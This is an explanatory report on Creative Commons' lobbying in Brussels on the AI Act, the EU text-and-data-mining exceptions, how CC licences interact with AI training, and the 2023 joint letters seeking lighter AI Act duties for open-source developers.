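# Creative Commons' EU lobbying on the AI Act, open source and text-and-data mining

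## Who is Creative Commons, and what does the public record show of its lobbying in Brussels?

Creative Commons (CC) is a US non-profit organisation that publishes the Creative Commons licences, free standard permissions that authors attach to their work so that others may share it. It also campaigns on copyright and has put its views to European Union (EU) institutions since at least 2012. Its recent European work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), to which two EU laws apply. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (Directive (EU) 2019/790, the CDSM Directive) sets the terms for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data. AI developers often cite those terms to defend training on copyrighted works. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the companies that build AI models.

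Creative Commons (CC) is legally Creative Commons Corporation, which its *Master Privacy Policy* describes as a Massachusetts charitable organisation. A CC licence lets anyone copy and share a work, and in most versions adapt it, without asking permission. Users must meet conditions such as giving credit, and the author keeps the copyright. In its annual report for 2023, Creative Commons (2024) dates the licences to 2002 and lists Wikipedia, Flickr, YouTube and Khan Academy among the platforms where people use them.

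Openly shared material is also easy for AI developers to collect in bulk, which gives Creative Commons a stake on both sides of the argument over training data. It says AI, copyright and the commons have been a focus of its community's recent conversations. It asks how to keep the commons healthy, which favours wide permission to reuse, and how creators can still have "agency" over what happens to their work, which favours some control. In 2021 Creative Commons published a statement on how its licences relate to the EU's mining rules.

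The evidence on who funds Creative Commons (CC) is thin. CC's *Public reports* page collects financial and governance documents, including its US tax-exemption letter and a lobbying policy. LittleSis' *Creative Commons*, a profile in a public database of ties between organisations and their backers, lists a donation from Google, with no amount or year, and two grants from the Hewlett Foundation, a US philanthropy, of $100,000 in 2012 and $10 million in 2015. LittleSis is a third party, and its list can't replace CC's own accounts. The list is evidence that at least one large technology company has given CC money, but it doesn't show how much, whether the giving continued while the EU negotiated the AI Act, or what share of CC's income came from technology firms. A critic would need that information to argue that CC speaks for its donors.

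### How the Transparency Register works

The EU Transparency Register is the public database in which organisations that try to influence EU law declare their aims, staff and money. The European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission run it under an agreement in force since 1 July 2021. It lists more than 17,000 organisations, according to *Who really has the EU's ear*, an article for Transparency International EU (Kergueno, 2026).

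Registration in the EU Transparency Register is voluntary, but the institutions make it necessary in practice by restricting some activities to registered organisations, which the register's *Guidelines* call "conditionality". Commissioners and the members of their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists. An organisation must also register to obtain a long-term pass to Parliament, speak at a committee's public hearing or take part in Parliament's intergroups. Much lobbying requires no registration. Unregistered organisations can publish open letters and position papers and answer public consultations, all of which the guidelines count as attempts to influence policy. The Commission only recommends that those who answer a consultation quote a register number. The guidelines' definition excludes chance encounters and replies to an official's specific request for expertise.

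Registrants write most of their own entries, including their goals, the EU files they target, the people involved, their affiliations and their finances. The register's secretariat screens new applications and can ask for corrections, but registrants remain responsible for accuracy. According to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a presentation for investigative journalists, the institutions supply only the data on Parliament badges and Commission meetings. The guidelines list two more automatic feeds, for seats on Commission expert groups and for consultation answers since July 2018, if the respondent gave its register number and agreed to publication. Dataharvest also calls the sanctions weak and some of the data implausible. It cites MCC Brussels, a think tank that it says operated without registering and failed to disclose its funding, until the campaign group Corporate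 Europe Observatory complained and the secretariat opened an investigation.

Staff figures include volunteers and consultants and are given in full-time equivalents (FTE). If a full-time week is 40 hours, three employees who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying count as 1.75 FTE.

The financial information a registrant must disclose depends on which interests it says it represents. A company or trade association that promotes its own or its members' interests estimates what it spent on EU lobbying. A consultancy reports the revenue from its clients. A body that declares that it does not represent commercial interests gives its total budget and funding sources instead. LobbyFacts' *Stichting Open Future* notes that such bodies have not had to provide a lobbying budget since 20 September 2021. A reader can therefore find out who funds such a body, but not what it spends on lobbying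 in Brussels. A missing lobbying figure in its entry does not indicate concealment or low spending.

The published lists of meetings are also incomplete. Until the end of 2024, the Commission published only the meetings of commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general. Since January 2025 it has also published those of officials with management functions, but LobbyFacts points out that it still does not proactively publish meetings with more junior staff, who do much of the drafting. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have had to declare meetings since July 2019, and the Parliament widened that duty in November 2023.

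### Creative Commons in the register

Creative Commons (CC) said it had registered and gave its register number, 15262256432-95, in *EC Consultation Opening Up Education* (2012), its answer to a Commission questionnaire. CC submitted the answer on 5 November 2012 with the support of 16 European affiliates.

A second trace is an email of 16 April 2014, *shall we join the EU IPR infringements observatory* (Vollmer, 2014), from the CC employee who had been the contact for the 2012 submission. CC's European volunteers were discussing whether to join an EU observatory on intellectual property infringements, which admitted only registered associations and international organisations. Vollmer replied that CC headquarters qualified because "we have a EU transparency register number", but suggested it might be better to send a "more purely Europe-focused org" such as COMMUNIA, a European association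 that campaigns for the public domain and of which CC was a member.

These two documents fix the number and show that CC had registered by November 2012. They leave the rest of the entry open:

- the date of first registration and the category
- the stated goals and the EU files named
- the number of staff and their full-time equivalent
- Parliament passes
- budget, funders and any lobbying costs
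- Commission meetings

They also do not show whether CC has kept the entry active continuously since 2014. CC's charitable status in Massachusetts does not establish how it described its interests, because under the guidelines registrants should go by their principal activity and not by legal form alone. A missing field does not mean that the value is zero.

### Consultations, letters and one crowded listing

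CC's public record outside the register is longer and consists mostly of consultation answers. In its 2012 submission, CC asked the Commission to require open licences for publicly funded educational materials, and to promote CC's own licences instead of writing new ones. That request served a public aim and also CC's interest in the standing of its licences.

CC was more active in the copyright reform that led to the CDSM Directive. In June 2016 Creative Commons (2016) reported that it and several European affiliates had answered the Commission's consultations through COMMUNIA, and it urged readers to respond too. In a letter later that year, Creative Commons (2016) asked the legislators in its own name to remove from the proposed directive a new right for press publishers to charge search engines for snippets. It argued that similar rights had failed in Spain and Germany and would frustrate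 authors who wanted to share without conditions. The legislators kept a version of the right as Article 15 of the directive. In September 2021 CC answered the consultation on the Data Act, an EU law on access to data. *Creative Commons Submission to the EU Public consultation on the Data Act* (Vézina, 2021) focused on the EU's special protection for databases and endorsed the submissions of COMMUNIA and Wikimedia Deutschland.

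COMMUNIA appears so often in the public record that it complicates any count of Creative Commons' lobbying. Creative Commons' *European Commission announces public consultation on the review of EU copyright rules* describes CC as a founding member of COMMUNIA and an active participant in it. But COMMUNIA has its own register number, so work that CC did through the association could appear in COMMUNIA's entry and not in CC's. It is just as easy to mistakenly attribute to CC a position that COMMUNIA took alone.

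CC also appears in the declared meetings of Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat MEP who wrote Parliament's 2026 report on copyright and generative AI. The profile *Axel VOSS*, on an independent site that republishes Parliament's meeting declarations, lists about 140 organisations in an entry for 1 September 2025 on "Copyright and generative AI". They include CC, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Netflix, the Premier League, an Ikea company and the medical device maker Zimmer Biomet.

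A row listing 140 organisations fits a large stakeholder event far better than a private meeting, and it doesn't show who spoke or what CC argued, if anything. Elsewhere in the same profile, Voss declared OpenAI and the German music industry association separately on 7 October 2025, and Universal Music and Warner Music together the next day. The profile has no individual or small-group row for CC between 22 October 2024 and 24 November 2025, and CC is also absent from a similar mass listing of 6 May 2025. Parliament's official page remains the authority, and the site directs readers there to verify each entry. The profile also covers only one MEP, so it cannot rule out meetings between CC and other MEPs.

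Voss's report, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), has an annex naming the lobbyists whose input Voss says went into it. The annex lists Wikimedia France, Meta and Anthropic, but not CC. CC's absence is weak evidence that it contributed nothing. The annex repeats many names, contains entries as vague as "Lawyer", and overlaps heavily with the May 2025 listing, so it may mostly reflect who came to the earlier event. Parliament adopted the resolution in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*.

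### Allies and opponents in numbers

Entries for organisations on either side of the copyright debate give some sense of scale. LobbyFacts, a project of Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, copies the register's data and keeps old versions. Its 2024 records cover two of CC's allies: Open Future, a Dutch think tank that listed the AI Act and its interaction with the copyright directive among its targets, and *Wikimedia Europe*, which coordinates European Wikimedia chapters. On the rightsholders' side, LobbyFacts has an entry for the *Groupement Européen des Sociétés d'Auteurs et Compositeurs* (GESAC), the umbrella group of authors' and composers' collecting societies.

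| Organisation | Date of entry | FTE | Parliament passes | High-level Commission meetings | Money declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future | 19 April 2024 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | €422,973, total budget for 2022 |
| Wikimedia Europe | spring 2024 | 4 | 3 | 1 | no lobbying budget |
| GESAC | 9 December 2024 | 2.25 | 3 | 49 | €600,000–699,999, lobbying costs |

Open Future ran its whole organisation in 2022 on less than GESAC reported for EU lobbying alone, though the two sums measure different things. Three donors supplied about 93% of Open Future's money that year, the largest being the Arcadia Fund with €300,000. Wikimedia Europe declared more staff time than GESAC but had only one high-level meeting, while GESAC had 49.

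The meeting counts are an imperfect measure of lobbying on AI. They can go back to December 2014, cover every subject, and may include duplicates, which LobbyFacts has found in the Commission's data. For example, one GESAC meeting in February 2022, with the cabinet of then commissioner Thierry Breton, dealt with the recovery of the cultural sector, buy-out contracts and music streaming. Even allowing generously for these limits, the rightsholder group had far more recorded access to the top of the Commission than either of CC's allies. CC itself can't be compared without its own staff, budget and meeting figures, and its allies' figures can't be used in their place.

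### How the EU made the rules

The Commission proposes EU laws. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each settle a position on the proposal and must then agree on a single text. They usually do so in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which the Commission also takes part. Timing matters for an outside organisation because a request made before Parliament votes can still become an amendment, while one made during the trilogue is mostly limited to the wording already under negotiation.

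The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, Parliament followed in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. During this process, Creative Commons set out a position on general-purpose AI in 2022 and signed two joint texts on open source in 2023. Its *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* came out on 23 October 2023, the day before a key trilogue meeting.

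Much of that activity concerned general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Parliament's 2023 text used "foundation model" for much the same thing. The duties for providers of GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The CDSM Directive was already law when the Commission proposed the AI Act. It contains two copyright exceptions for text-and-data mining. For scientific research, Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works they have lawful access to, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right.

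## What does Creative Commons want from the EU's text-and-data-mining exception?

Creative Commons (CC) wants the EU to keep its exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), including the opt-out in Article 4. It has said since 2021 that putting a CC licence on a work does not opt that work out. In 2026 it also asked for a levy on commercial AI systems to help pay for the shared sources of information that AI depends on.

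### What Articles 3 and 4 allow

Mining a work usually involves copying it, which normally requires the rightsholder's permission. An exception removes that requirement. The CDSM Directive defines mining broadly. Its definition, quoted in *Copyright & Licensing*, a guide from the association of European research libraries (LIBER), gives "patterns, trends and correlations" as examples of what mining may produce.

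Under Article 3, the research exception, a library subscription can provide lawful access. Research and heritage institutions may keep their copies for further research and to verify results, according to Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026). A publisher cannot take the right away by contract.

Article 4, the general exception, has stricter terms. Kresse (2025) explains in *Copyright aspects of training and using AI* that it covers copying and extraction but not distribution or publication. Miners may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. This limit is vague, and Kresse's slides put three question marks after it. Contracts and opt-outs can both override Article 4.

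Article 4(3) requires a rightsholder to opt out expressly and "in an appropriate manner". Under Recital 18, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, only machine-readable means are appropriate for content that is publicly available online. These include metadata and a website's terms and conditions. For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough.

This standard is not entirely clear. Website terms are usually written for people, and a crawler (a program that collects web pages) may not detect a refusal of mining in them. Many sites instead rely on robots.txt, a short file specifying which parts of a site crawlers may visit.

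### Why CC says its licences are not opt-outs

All six CC licences require credit (BY). Some add further terms: NonCommercial (NC) bars commercial use, NoDerivatives (ND) bars sharing adapted versions, and ShareAlike (SA) requires adaptations to carry the same licence. After 2019 it was unclear whether a term such as NC or ND counted as an opt-out under Article 4(3).

On 17 December 2021, after a public consultation, CC concluded in the *Creative Commons Statement on the Opt-Out Exception Regime* (Lazarova, Margoni and colleagues, 2021) that its licences can never be read as a reservation of rights. Three of the eight contributors worked for CC. CC lists the others as from its Bulgarian chapter, the university KU Leuven, the digital heritage platform Europeana, the Shuttleworth Foundation and the library federation IFLA.

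Their textual argument is that a licence's NC or ND term doesn't bind anyone who mines under Article 4, because the licence itself doesn't apply. Some mining involves no act that copyright controls, so it needs no licence. Where mining does involve such an act, section 2(a)(2) of the CC BY 4.0 licence provides that if an exception or limitation to copyright applies, "this Public License does not apply". They count Article 4 as one because the directive titles it an "exception or limitation" and because, like other exceptions, it frees users from asking permission.

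Taken alone, this reasoning is circular. Article 4 applies only if nobody has reserved the right, so CC can't assume it applies when the issue is whether the licence contains a reservation. Section 8 of the licence largely resolves this by forbidding any reading that would restrict a use people could lawfully make without permission. If a photographer publishes a picture with no licence and no opt-out, anyone may mine it under Article 4. Treating NC as an opt-out would restrict that use, which Section 8 rules out. The directive's wording also supports CC's position, since it requires an express reservation and neither NC nor ND mentions mining.

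CC also argues from the purpose of its licences, which is to let the public do more than ordinary copyright allows. If a licence counted as an opt-out, a photographer who shared a picture under it would have more control over mining than one who kept all rights and said nothing. Lazarova and colleagues call that result "incongruous". The Nexa Center, a research centre at the Polytechnic University of Turin, agrees that NC and ND are not opt-outs, but its reasons are so close to CC's that it adds little independent support.

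CC accepts that a licensor can opt out separately, for example through a website's metadata. Lazarova and colleagues illustrate the effect with a CC BY-NC work, which could be a photograph. Unless the photographer opts out separately, Article 4 applies and even a company may mine the photograph. If the photographer does opt out, the licence governs instead. The licence is irrevocable and already permits non-commercial use, so non-commercial mining stays lawful, but a company mining for profit needs the photographer's permission.

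| Who mines the CC BY-NC photograph | No separate opt-out | Separate opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| A university, for scientific research | Allowed by Article 3 | Allowed by Article 3 |
| Anyone else, non-commercially | Allowed by Article 4 | Allowed by the licence |
| A company, commercially | Allowed by Article 4 | Needs permission |

An opt-out likewise has almost no effect on a work under plain CC BY, because that licence already permits commercial copying. In its primer on AI training, Creative Commons says that the BY, SA and ND terms apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, while NC applies to every use that needs copyright permission. NC is therefore the only term that would stop a company from copying an opted-out work for training. ND and SA would apply later if the company released a model or an output that counted as an adaptation.

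### What creators meant by NC and ND

Many people chose NC to stop companies from profiting from their work, or ND to stop others from altering it. On CC's reading, a company can train a commercial model on that work without asking or paying. ERCIM News, the magazine of a European informatics research consortium, noted that the mining exceptions could be used to circumvent the terms of CC licences. Creative Commons' *We Asked, You Answered*, a summary of community feedback from August 2025, records frustration that the licences did not work against AI training as some creators had expected, and concern that CC was putting AI companies ahead of creators.

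The objection is legally weak. To opt out under Article 4(3), a rightsholder must expressly reserve the use, and a private intention behind the choice of licence is not an express reservation. The complaint is really about the directive. Before Article 4, a company that needed permission to mine an NC-licensed photograph would not have got it from the licence. The directive changed that default for all works, CC-licensed or not.

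The objection is much stronger as a description of what creators want, and CC now largely accepts it. In *Update on CC Signals* (2026), Creative Commons conceded that its licences "do not capture the full range of intentions" that creators have about AI. A separate opt-out is also a poor remedy for many creators, because someone who posts pictures on another company's platform usually can't edit its robots.txt file.

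CC has nevertheless declined to change the licences, for two reasons it gave in the April 2026 update. The first is that the licences deliberately cover only copyright and related rights, and CC's trademark policy forbids people from calling a work CC-licensed if they add restrictions. The second is that CC's users disagree deeply about any control over AI uses outside copyright, which some regard as "a betrayal" and others as "an imperative".

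CC also does not recommend a stricter licence as a defence. *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) warns that this is "not an effective approach" and may block uses the author would welcome, such as translation. CC reviewed its general advice in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (September 2026) and left it substantially unchanged. It still recommends choosing the most flexible licence that suits the work.

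### From free training to conditions

CC's view of AI training has changed more than its view of the licences. *CC's Engagement on EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, from October 2022, ends by asserting that "training AI on copyrighted works should not be limited". Read literally, that would rule out the Article 4 opt-out. But it was half a sentence in a post mainly about other parts of the AI Act, and CC did not argue for it there.

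A year later, in their joint statement of October 2023, CC and COMMUNIA called the TDM exceptions "a suitable framework for AI training". That framework includes the opt-out, so CC had moved from opposing limits to accepting the one in the directive. But it remained wary of how people would use the opt-out. In a 2024 paper for a workshop of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, CC described broad opt-outs as "blunt instruments" and proposed new tools for expressing preferences.

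Those tools became CC signals, which CC put forward as a draft in June 2025. A signal lets the holder of a large collection of data state the terms on which AI developers may use it. Creative Commons' *cc-signals* (2025), the technical documentation, offers four versions:

- Credit: the developer cites the dataset and, where feasible, links outputs to the collection.
- Credit and direct contribution: the developer also gives money or help in kind to the collection's holder.
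- Credit and ecosystem contribution: the developer also supports the commons more widely.
- Credit and open: the developer also makes the resulting model open.

The signals build on a vocabulary that the IETF is developing for robots.txt files and web page headers. For example, a publisher can use `train-genai=n;exceptions=cc-cr-ec` to refuse generative AI training unless the developer gives credit and contributes to the ecosystem.

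CC has not said whether a signal is meant as an opt-out under Article 4(3). CC's *Why CC Signals* (2025) suggests it isn't, because it says people who want to refuse all machine reuse don't need a signal, which is for those "who want to keep sharing, but with some terms attached". But the code starts with a machine-readable "no", and CC accepts in its documentation that a signal may have legal effect where the person applying it holds the copyright. CC had not decided whether the declarations that accompany signals would be legal documents or only explanations.

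Even if CC did intend signals as opt-outs, they would not always work. Only a rightsholder can make a reservation, so a signal from an archive that doesn't hold the rights to the works in its collection should have no effect under Article 4(3). And by the reasoning of the 2021 statement, a company could still copy a CC BY work under its licence even if a signal meant the exception no longer applied.

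Feedback on the draft pushed CC towards enforcement. In its April 2026 update, CC said its community had consistently told it that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (May 2026) backs "carefully scoped AI opt-outs" that would leave room for preservation by heritage institutions and for non-profit research and education. CC had proposed additions to the IETF vocabulary for this purpose. It also announced work on a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and others set enforceable conditions for access to whole collections. These could include more conditions for heavy users and none for public interest uses.

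CC called this a "paradigm shift", which is fair, because its 2021 statement rested on the principle that CC's tools don't restrict what copyright leaves free, while the new tool would reach beyond copyright. EU law leaves room for it, because contracts can override Article 4, though not Article 3. Much about the framework is still undecided. *Seven Questions about CC Signals* (2026), a post on the scholarly publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, reports that CC didn't reply to several inquiries about it. In November 2026, CC brought open knowledge organisations together in Chicago to refine the first legal tool, and it plans an alpha version for early 2027.

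### Does Article 4 cover generative AI at all?

CC's position assumes that training a generative model is a form of mining. In the Creative Commons issue brief *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), Noory and Slater state that AI training "involves text and data mining", so Article 4 allows it unless the rightsholder has opted out. They acknowledge that the scope of the exceptions is still debated.

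The directive's wording supports the view that the exception covers AI training, because training extracts statistical patterns from data and the definition of mining expressly mentions patterns. EARE, an alliance that campaigns for research access to data, cites Recital 105 of the AI Act as confirmation in its *Joint statement on the European Parliament's own-initiative report* (2026). Under that recital, developers of general-purpose models need authorisation to mine works whose owners have opted out, which implies that they can otherwise rely on the exception. A recital can guide how a court reads a law, but it doesn't create a rule, and this one belongs to a different law from the exception.

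Scholars who doubt that Article 4 fits generative AI argue that conventional mining produces information about works, while a generative model produces new text, images or music that may compete with them. In its resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament drew a similar contrast between generative AI and systems that mainly classify or predict. It noted "ambiguities" and asked for swift clarification, but did not declare Article 4 inapplicable. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, may provide that clarification. It had a case on Article 4 pending (C-250/25) when the Commission replied to the resolution.

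Whether the exception covers AI training matters a great deal to CC. If it did not, developers would need permission for every protected work they copied, and CC licences would become one of the main sources of that permission. NonCommercial (NC) terms would then bar commercial training, even if the rightsholder had not separately opted out.

### CC and the EU's copyright review

In its non-binding resolution, Parliament argues against leaving the rules alone. It calls current copyright law "insufficient to address the challenge of licensing" works for generative AI and describes opt-outs as often impractical. It asks the Commission to assess tools for opting out in a few standard formats, with the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) keeping the list. It also wants a working licensing market and a rebuttable presumption of use. If a developer failed to disclose its training data properly,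 a court would presume that it had used the protected works unless the developer proved otherwise.

These demands respond to a real weakness in Article 4. An opt-out is of little use if the rightsholder can't find out whether a developer obeyed it, and rightsholders who don't opt out receive no payment under the exception. But the remedies also have drawbacks. The EARE statement warned that the presumption could deter researchers and start-ups from building models. COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026) recommended that Parliament's legal affairs committee reject the report, arguing that the report created more uncertainty than it resolved.

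Neither text can be taken as CC's view. No CC submission has been found on Parliament's file (2025/2058(INI)) or in the Commission's consultation on opt-out protocols. The only trace found of CC on the Parliament file is its name in the mass listing for Axel Voss's September 2025 event. The Commission's consultation ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*. The Commission was seeking views on which technical signals AI developers should have to respect, a subject on which CC was developing its own proposal. Open Future (2026) responded with an assessment of the existing mechanisms.

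CC did answer the Commission's next request, a call for evidence on the review of the CDSM Directive and on possible new copyright legislation. The European Commission (2026) announced the call on 18 May 2026, and it closed on 25 June with 432 responses. According to Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026), CC and COMMUNIA both proposed keeping the TDM exception and its opt-out while adding a levy on commercial AI systems. The money would go to an "information ecosystem fund" to sustain the shared infrastructure that AI relies on, not to compensation for individual acts of copying.

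That account is second-hand and comes from an ally with its own proposal. Open Future wants a levy too, but would replace the opt-out with a right to payment that creators could not waive. It used a language model to classify the responses and says its counts are best read as orders of magnitude. They still give a useful picture of where CC stands:

| Position in the call for evidence | Responses |
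|---|---|
| Keep the Article 4 framework but strengthen the opt-out | 105 |
| Exclude generative AI training from the exception | 72 |
| Consider current opt-out signalling broken | 151 |
| Prefer direct licensing as the route to payment | 125 |
| Support a statutory levy on AI providers | 7 |

CC's defence of the exception put it on the same side as much of the technology industry, where 19 of 33 responses wanted Article 4 left as it is. The levy sets CC apart from most of those respondents, and from Meta, which wanted to abolish the opt-out. It also leaves CC far from the rightsholders. *Gen AI & Copyright*, from the authors' societies' group GESAC, called for licensing and fair remuneration, and a fund for shared infrastructure would provide neither. Parliament is a little closer to CC on this point. It opposed a flat-rate payment in exchange for a general licence to train, but asked the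 Commission to consider the sustainability of online encyclopaedias, libraries and archives.

The European Commission told Parliament in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that the review would examine the effect of the TDM exceptions and whether the law needed adjusting. It promised to explore measures on licensing and enforcement but did not commit to the presumption of use. It is also working with interested groups on an agreed list of opt-out protocols, and it held a workshop on them on 2 June 2026, as CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) reports.

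The Commission also funded a study of a central opt-out registry, which would use digital fingerprints to identify works even after someone had renamed or reformatted them. The study found that the technology could help, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Such a registry might suit a photographer whose pictures circulate on sites she doesn't control. But some of the largest rightsholder groups oppose the idea. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, told the Commission that a central registry would add "administrative and bureaucratic hurdles". By late July 2026 the process was still at the evidence-gathering stage, and Article 4 had not changed since its adoption in 2019.

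## What did the 2023 joint letters on open source ask for, and what did the AI Act give?

In 2023, CC signed two joint texts that asked the EU to lighten the AI Act's duties for people who develop AI in the open. They were a letter of 14 April to four MEPs and a policy paper of 26 July, which some news reports also called an open letter. The adopted Act exempts most openly released general-purpose AI (GPAI) models from some duties, but not the most capable ones. In places, this relief goes further than CC and its allies had asked.

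Open-source software is code that anyone may use, study, change and share. An open AI model usually comes with its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that others can run and adapt it on their own machines.

### The April letter

In early 2023 MEPs were drafting an exemption for open-source AI. Their draft of 23 March exempted open-source "components", including models, from the Act unless a provider put them on the market or into service as part of a high-risk system, a banned one, or one with transparency duties, such as a chatbot. A final sentence excluded all general-purpose models from the exemption.

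In the April letter, *AI Act open source exemption*, eight organisations asked the MEPs Brando Benifei, Dragoș Tudorache, Sergey Lagodinsky and Axel Voss to delete that sentence. The signatories were CC, Open Future, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe, the code-hosting company GitHub, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and two non-profit research groups, EleutherAI and LAION. They accepted the other limits in the draft and agreed that the risks of general-purpose AI "warrant careful regulatory scrutiny". They thought the Act should cover an open general-purpose model once someone used it commercially or in a high-risk setting, but not while researchers were only sharing and studying it.

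Their main example was a set of 16 language models that EleutherAI had released for research. Each model has 154 versions saved at different stages of training, so that scientists can study how its behaviour develops. Parliament's planned Article 28b would have required providers to register their general-purpose models in an EU database. If every saved version counted as a model, EleutherAI would have had to make 2,464 entries.

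That figure is a worst case that assumes regulators would treat each saved version as a separate model and that posting a model online for researchers would trigger Article 28b. The draft was unclear on the second point. In *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Open Future pointed out that Article 28b expressly covered open-source models, while under Recital 12b, making components available on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market.

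Parliament kept the sentence in its committees' report of 11 May and again in its June position. The June text, reproduced on EUR-Lex, still says in Article 2(5e) that the exemption "shall not apply to foundation models". MEPs had changed nothing of substance except the name of the excluded models, so the April letter failed in its immediate aim.

### The July paper

With Parliament's position settled, CC, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future turned to the trilogue. Their joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, made five recommendations:

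- Define "AI component", a term that Parliament had used without saying what it covered.
- Make clear that developing open-source components together and posting them in public repositories does not bring developers under the Act.
- Keep the AI Office that Parliament had proposed, and have it work with open-source developers.
- Let researchers carry out limited tests in real-world conditions.
- Set proportionate duties for foundation models.

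On testing, the signatories wanted to protect public demonstrations, which let people without programming skills look for a model's faults. Parliament had exempted research from the Act but not "testing in real world conditions". That limit was reasonable because, as Open Future acknowledged, civil society groups feared that a company or public body could otherwise try out AI on real people, call it research and avoid the safeguards.

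Most of the paper's criticism concerned Article 28b. The signatories thought Parliament had written it for large companies with finished products, and they objected to four duties in particular.

The signatories called the quality management system "the biggest obstacle". Such a system normally depends on a final product with a known standard to meet and on staff who understand both the law and the technology, and a volunteer project may have neither. The signatories also objected to keeping documentation for ten years, because an informal group may have nobody who can take on that responsibility. EleutherAI itself was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. The signatories also argued that open projects often train models on someone else's computing cluster, where only the operator can measure energy use accurately.

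The signatories' objection to outside auditors was weaker. They feared that Article 28b(2)(a) would force developers to hire costly specialists. But Parliament's wording required "appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts", which makes the experts an example, not a requirement. They also kept (2)(a) among the duties they thought should apply to everyone, and proposed no new wording for it.

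They proposed two tiers of obligations for foundation models. All models on the market or in service would have to meet Article 28b(2)(a), (b), (e) and (4), which covered risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and some extra duties for generative AI. Only an upper tier of models would have to meet the rest of Article 28b, including quality management, registration, energy logging and ten years of record keeping.

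The paper describes that upper tier in two slightly different ways. One passage includes models that "are commercially deployed or reach a particular threshold". The next includes models made available on the market, and models that are both put into service and above a threshold. If developers publish the weights of a very capable model without selling or running it, the first wording would put the model in the upper tier because of its capability, but the second might leave it out. Open Future's own announcement (2023) mentioned only commercial use as the dividing line.

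In a blog post of the same title, CC said that open approaches should not make the use of AI "fully exempt" from the Act, and recognised that open-source AI can make harmful uses available to more people. But two of the proposals would together have freed developers who only published a model from duties under either tier. The proposed baseline covered only models on the market or in service, and the signatories wanted the Act to say that posting a model in a public repository counted as neither.

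### What the adopted Act exempts

The adopted Act does not contain the sentence that the April letter attacked, but it also does not give general-purpose models the broad exemption that the signatories wanted. Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts open-source AI *systems*, meaning complete applications and not the models inside them. The exemption does not cover high-risk uses, the practices banned by Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50. The developer of an open-source chatbot, for example, must still make sure that people know they are talking to a machine.

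GPAI models have their own, narrower exemption. Article 53(2) exempts providers of qualifying open models from writing technical documentation for regulators and from preparing information for companies that build on the model (European Commission, *Article 53*, consolidated to July 2026). Article 54(6) also exempts qualifying providers from outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it (*Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*). EleutherAI, which is based in the United States, could benefit from the second exemption.

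The table compares Parliament's Article 28b, the July signatories' proposals, and the adopted Act's rules for open models that qualify for the exemption and do not pose systemic risk.

| Duty in Parliament's Article 28b | July paper | Open model under the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks, (2)(a) | All models | Not required |
| Govern training data, (2)(b) | All models | Not required |
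| Write technical documentation, (2)(e) | All models | Exempt |
| Summarise training data, (4)(c) | All generative models | Required |
| Test performance and safety, (2)(c) | Upper tier | Not required |
| Log energy use, (2)(d) | Upper tier | Exempt |
| Run a quality management system, (2)(f) | Upper tier | Not required |
| Register the model, (2)(g) | Upper tier | Not required |
| Keep documentation for ten years, (3) | Upper tier | Exempt |

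On the issues in the first three rows, the Act gave open-source developers more than CC had asked for. The July signatories accepted that every foundation model in use should come with a risk assessment, data governance and technical documentation. The legislators dropped the first two as general duties and exempted open models from the third.

Their other recommendations had mixed results. The Act includes an AI Office within the Commission. It describes AI components only in Recital 103, under which they include software, data, models, tools, services and processes. Under the same recital, posting components in an open repository does not in itself count as making money from them. That is less than the signatories wanted, because the Commission treats a model's first release through a public repository as one way of placing it on the market. The legislators also exempted systems and models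 built solely for scientific research, an exemption similar to a Council provision the signatories had praised. But the wider research exemption in Article 2(8) still does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 25(4) requires a company that sells a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and help they will provide. Suppliers who publish tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, much like a provision in Parliament's text that the July signatories supported. The exemption again leaves out general-purpose models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* fairly warns developers that the Act's open-source exemptions "are not blank cheques".

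Every provider of an open GPAI model must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text-and-data mining, and must publish a summary of the model's training data. The reason, according to Recital 104 (reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX), is that releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on or whether the developer respected copyright.

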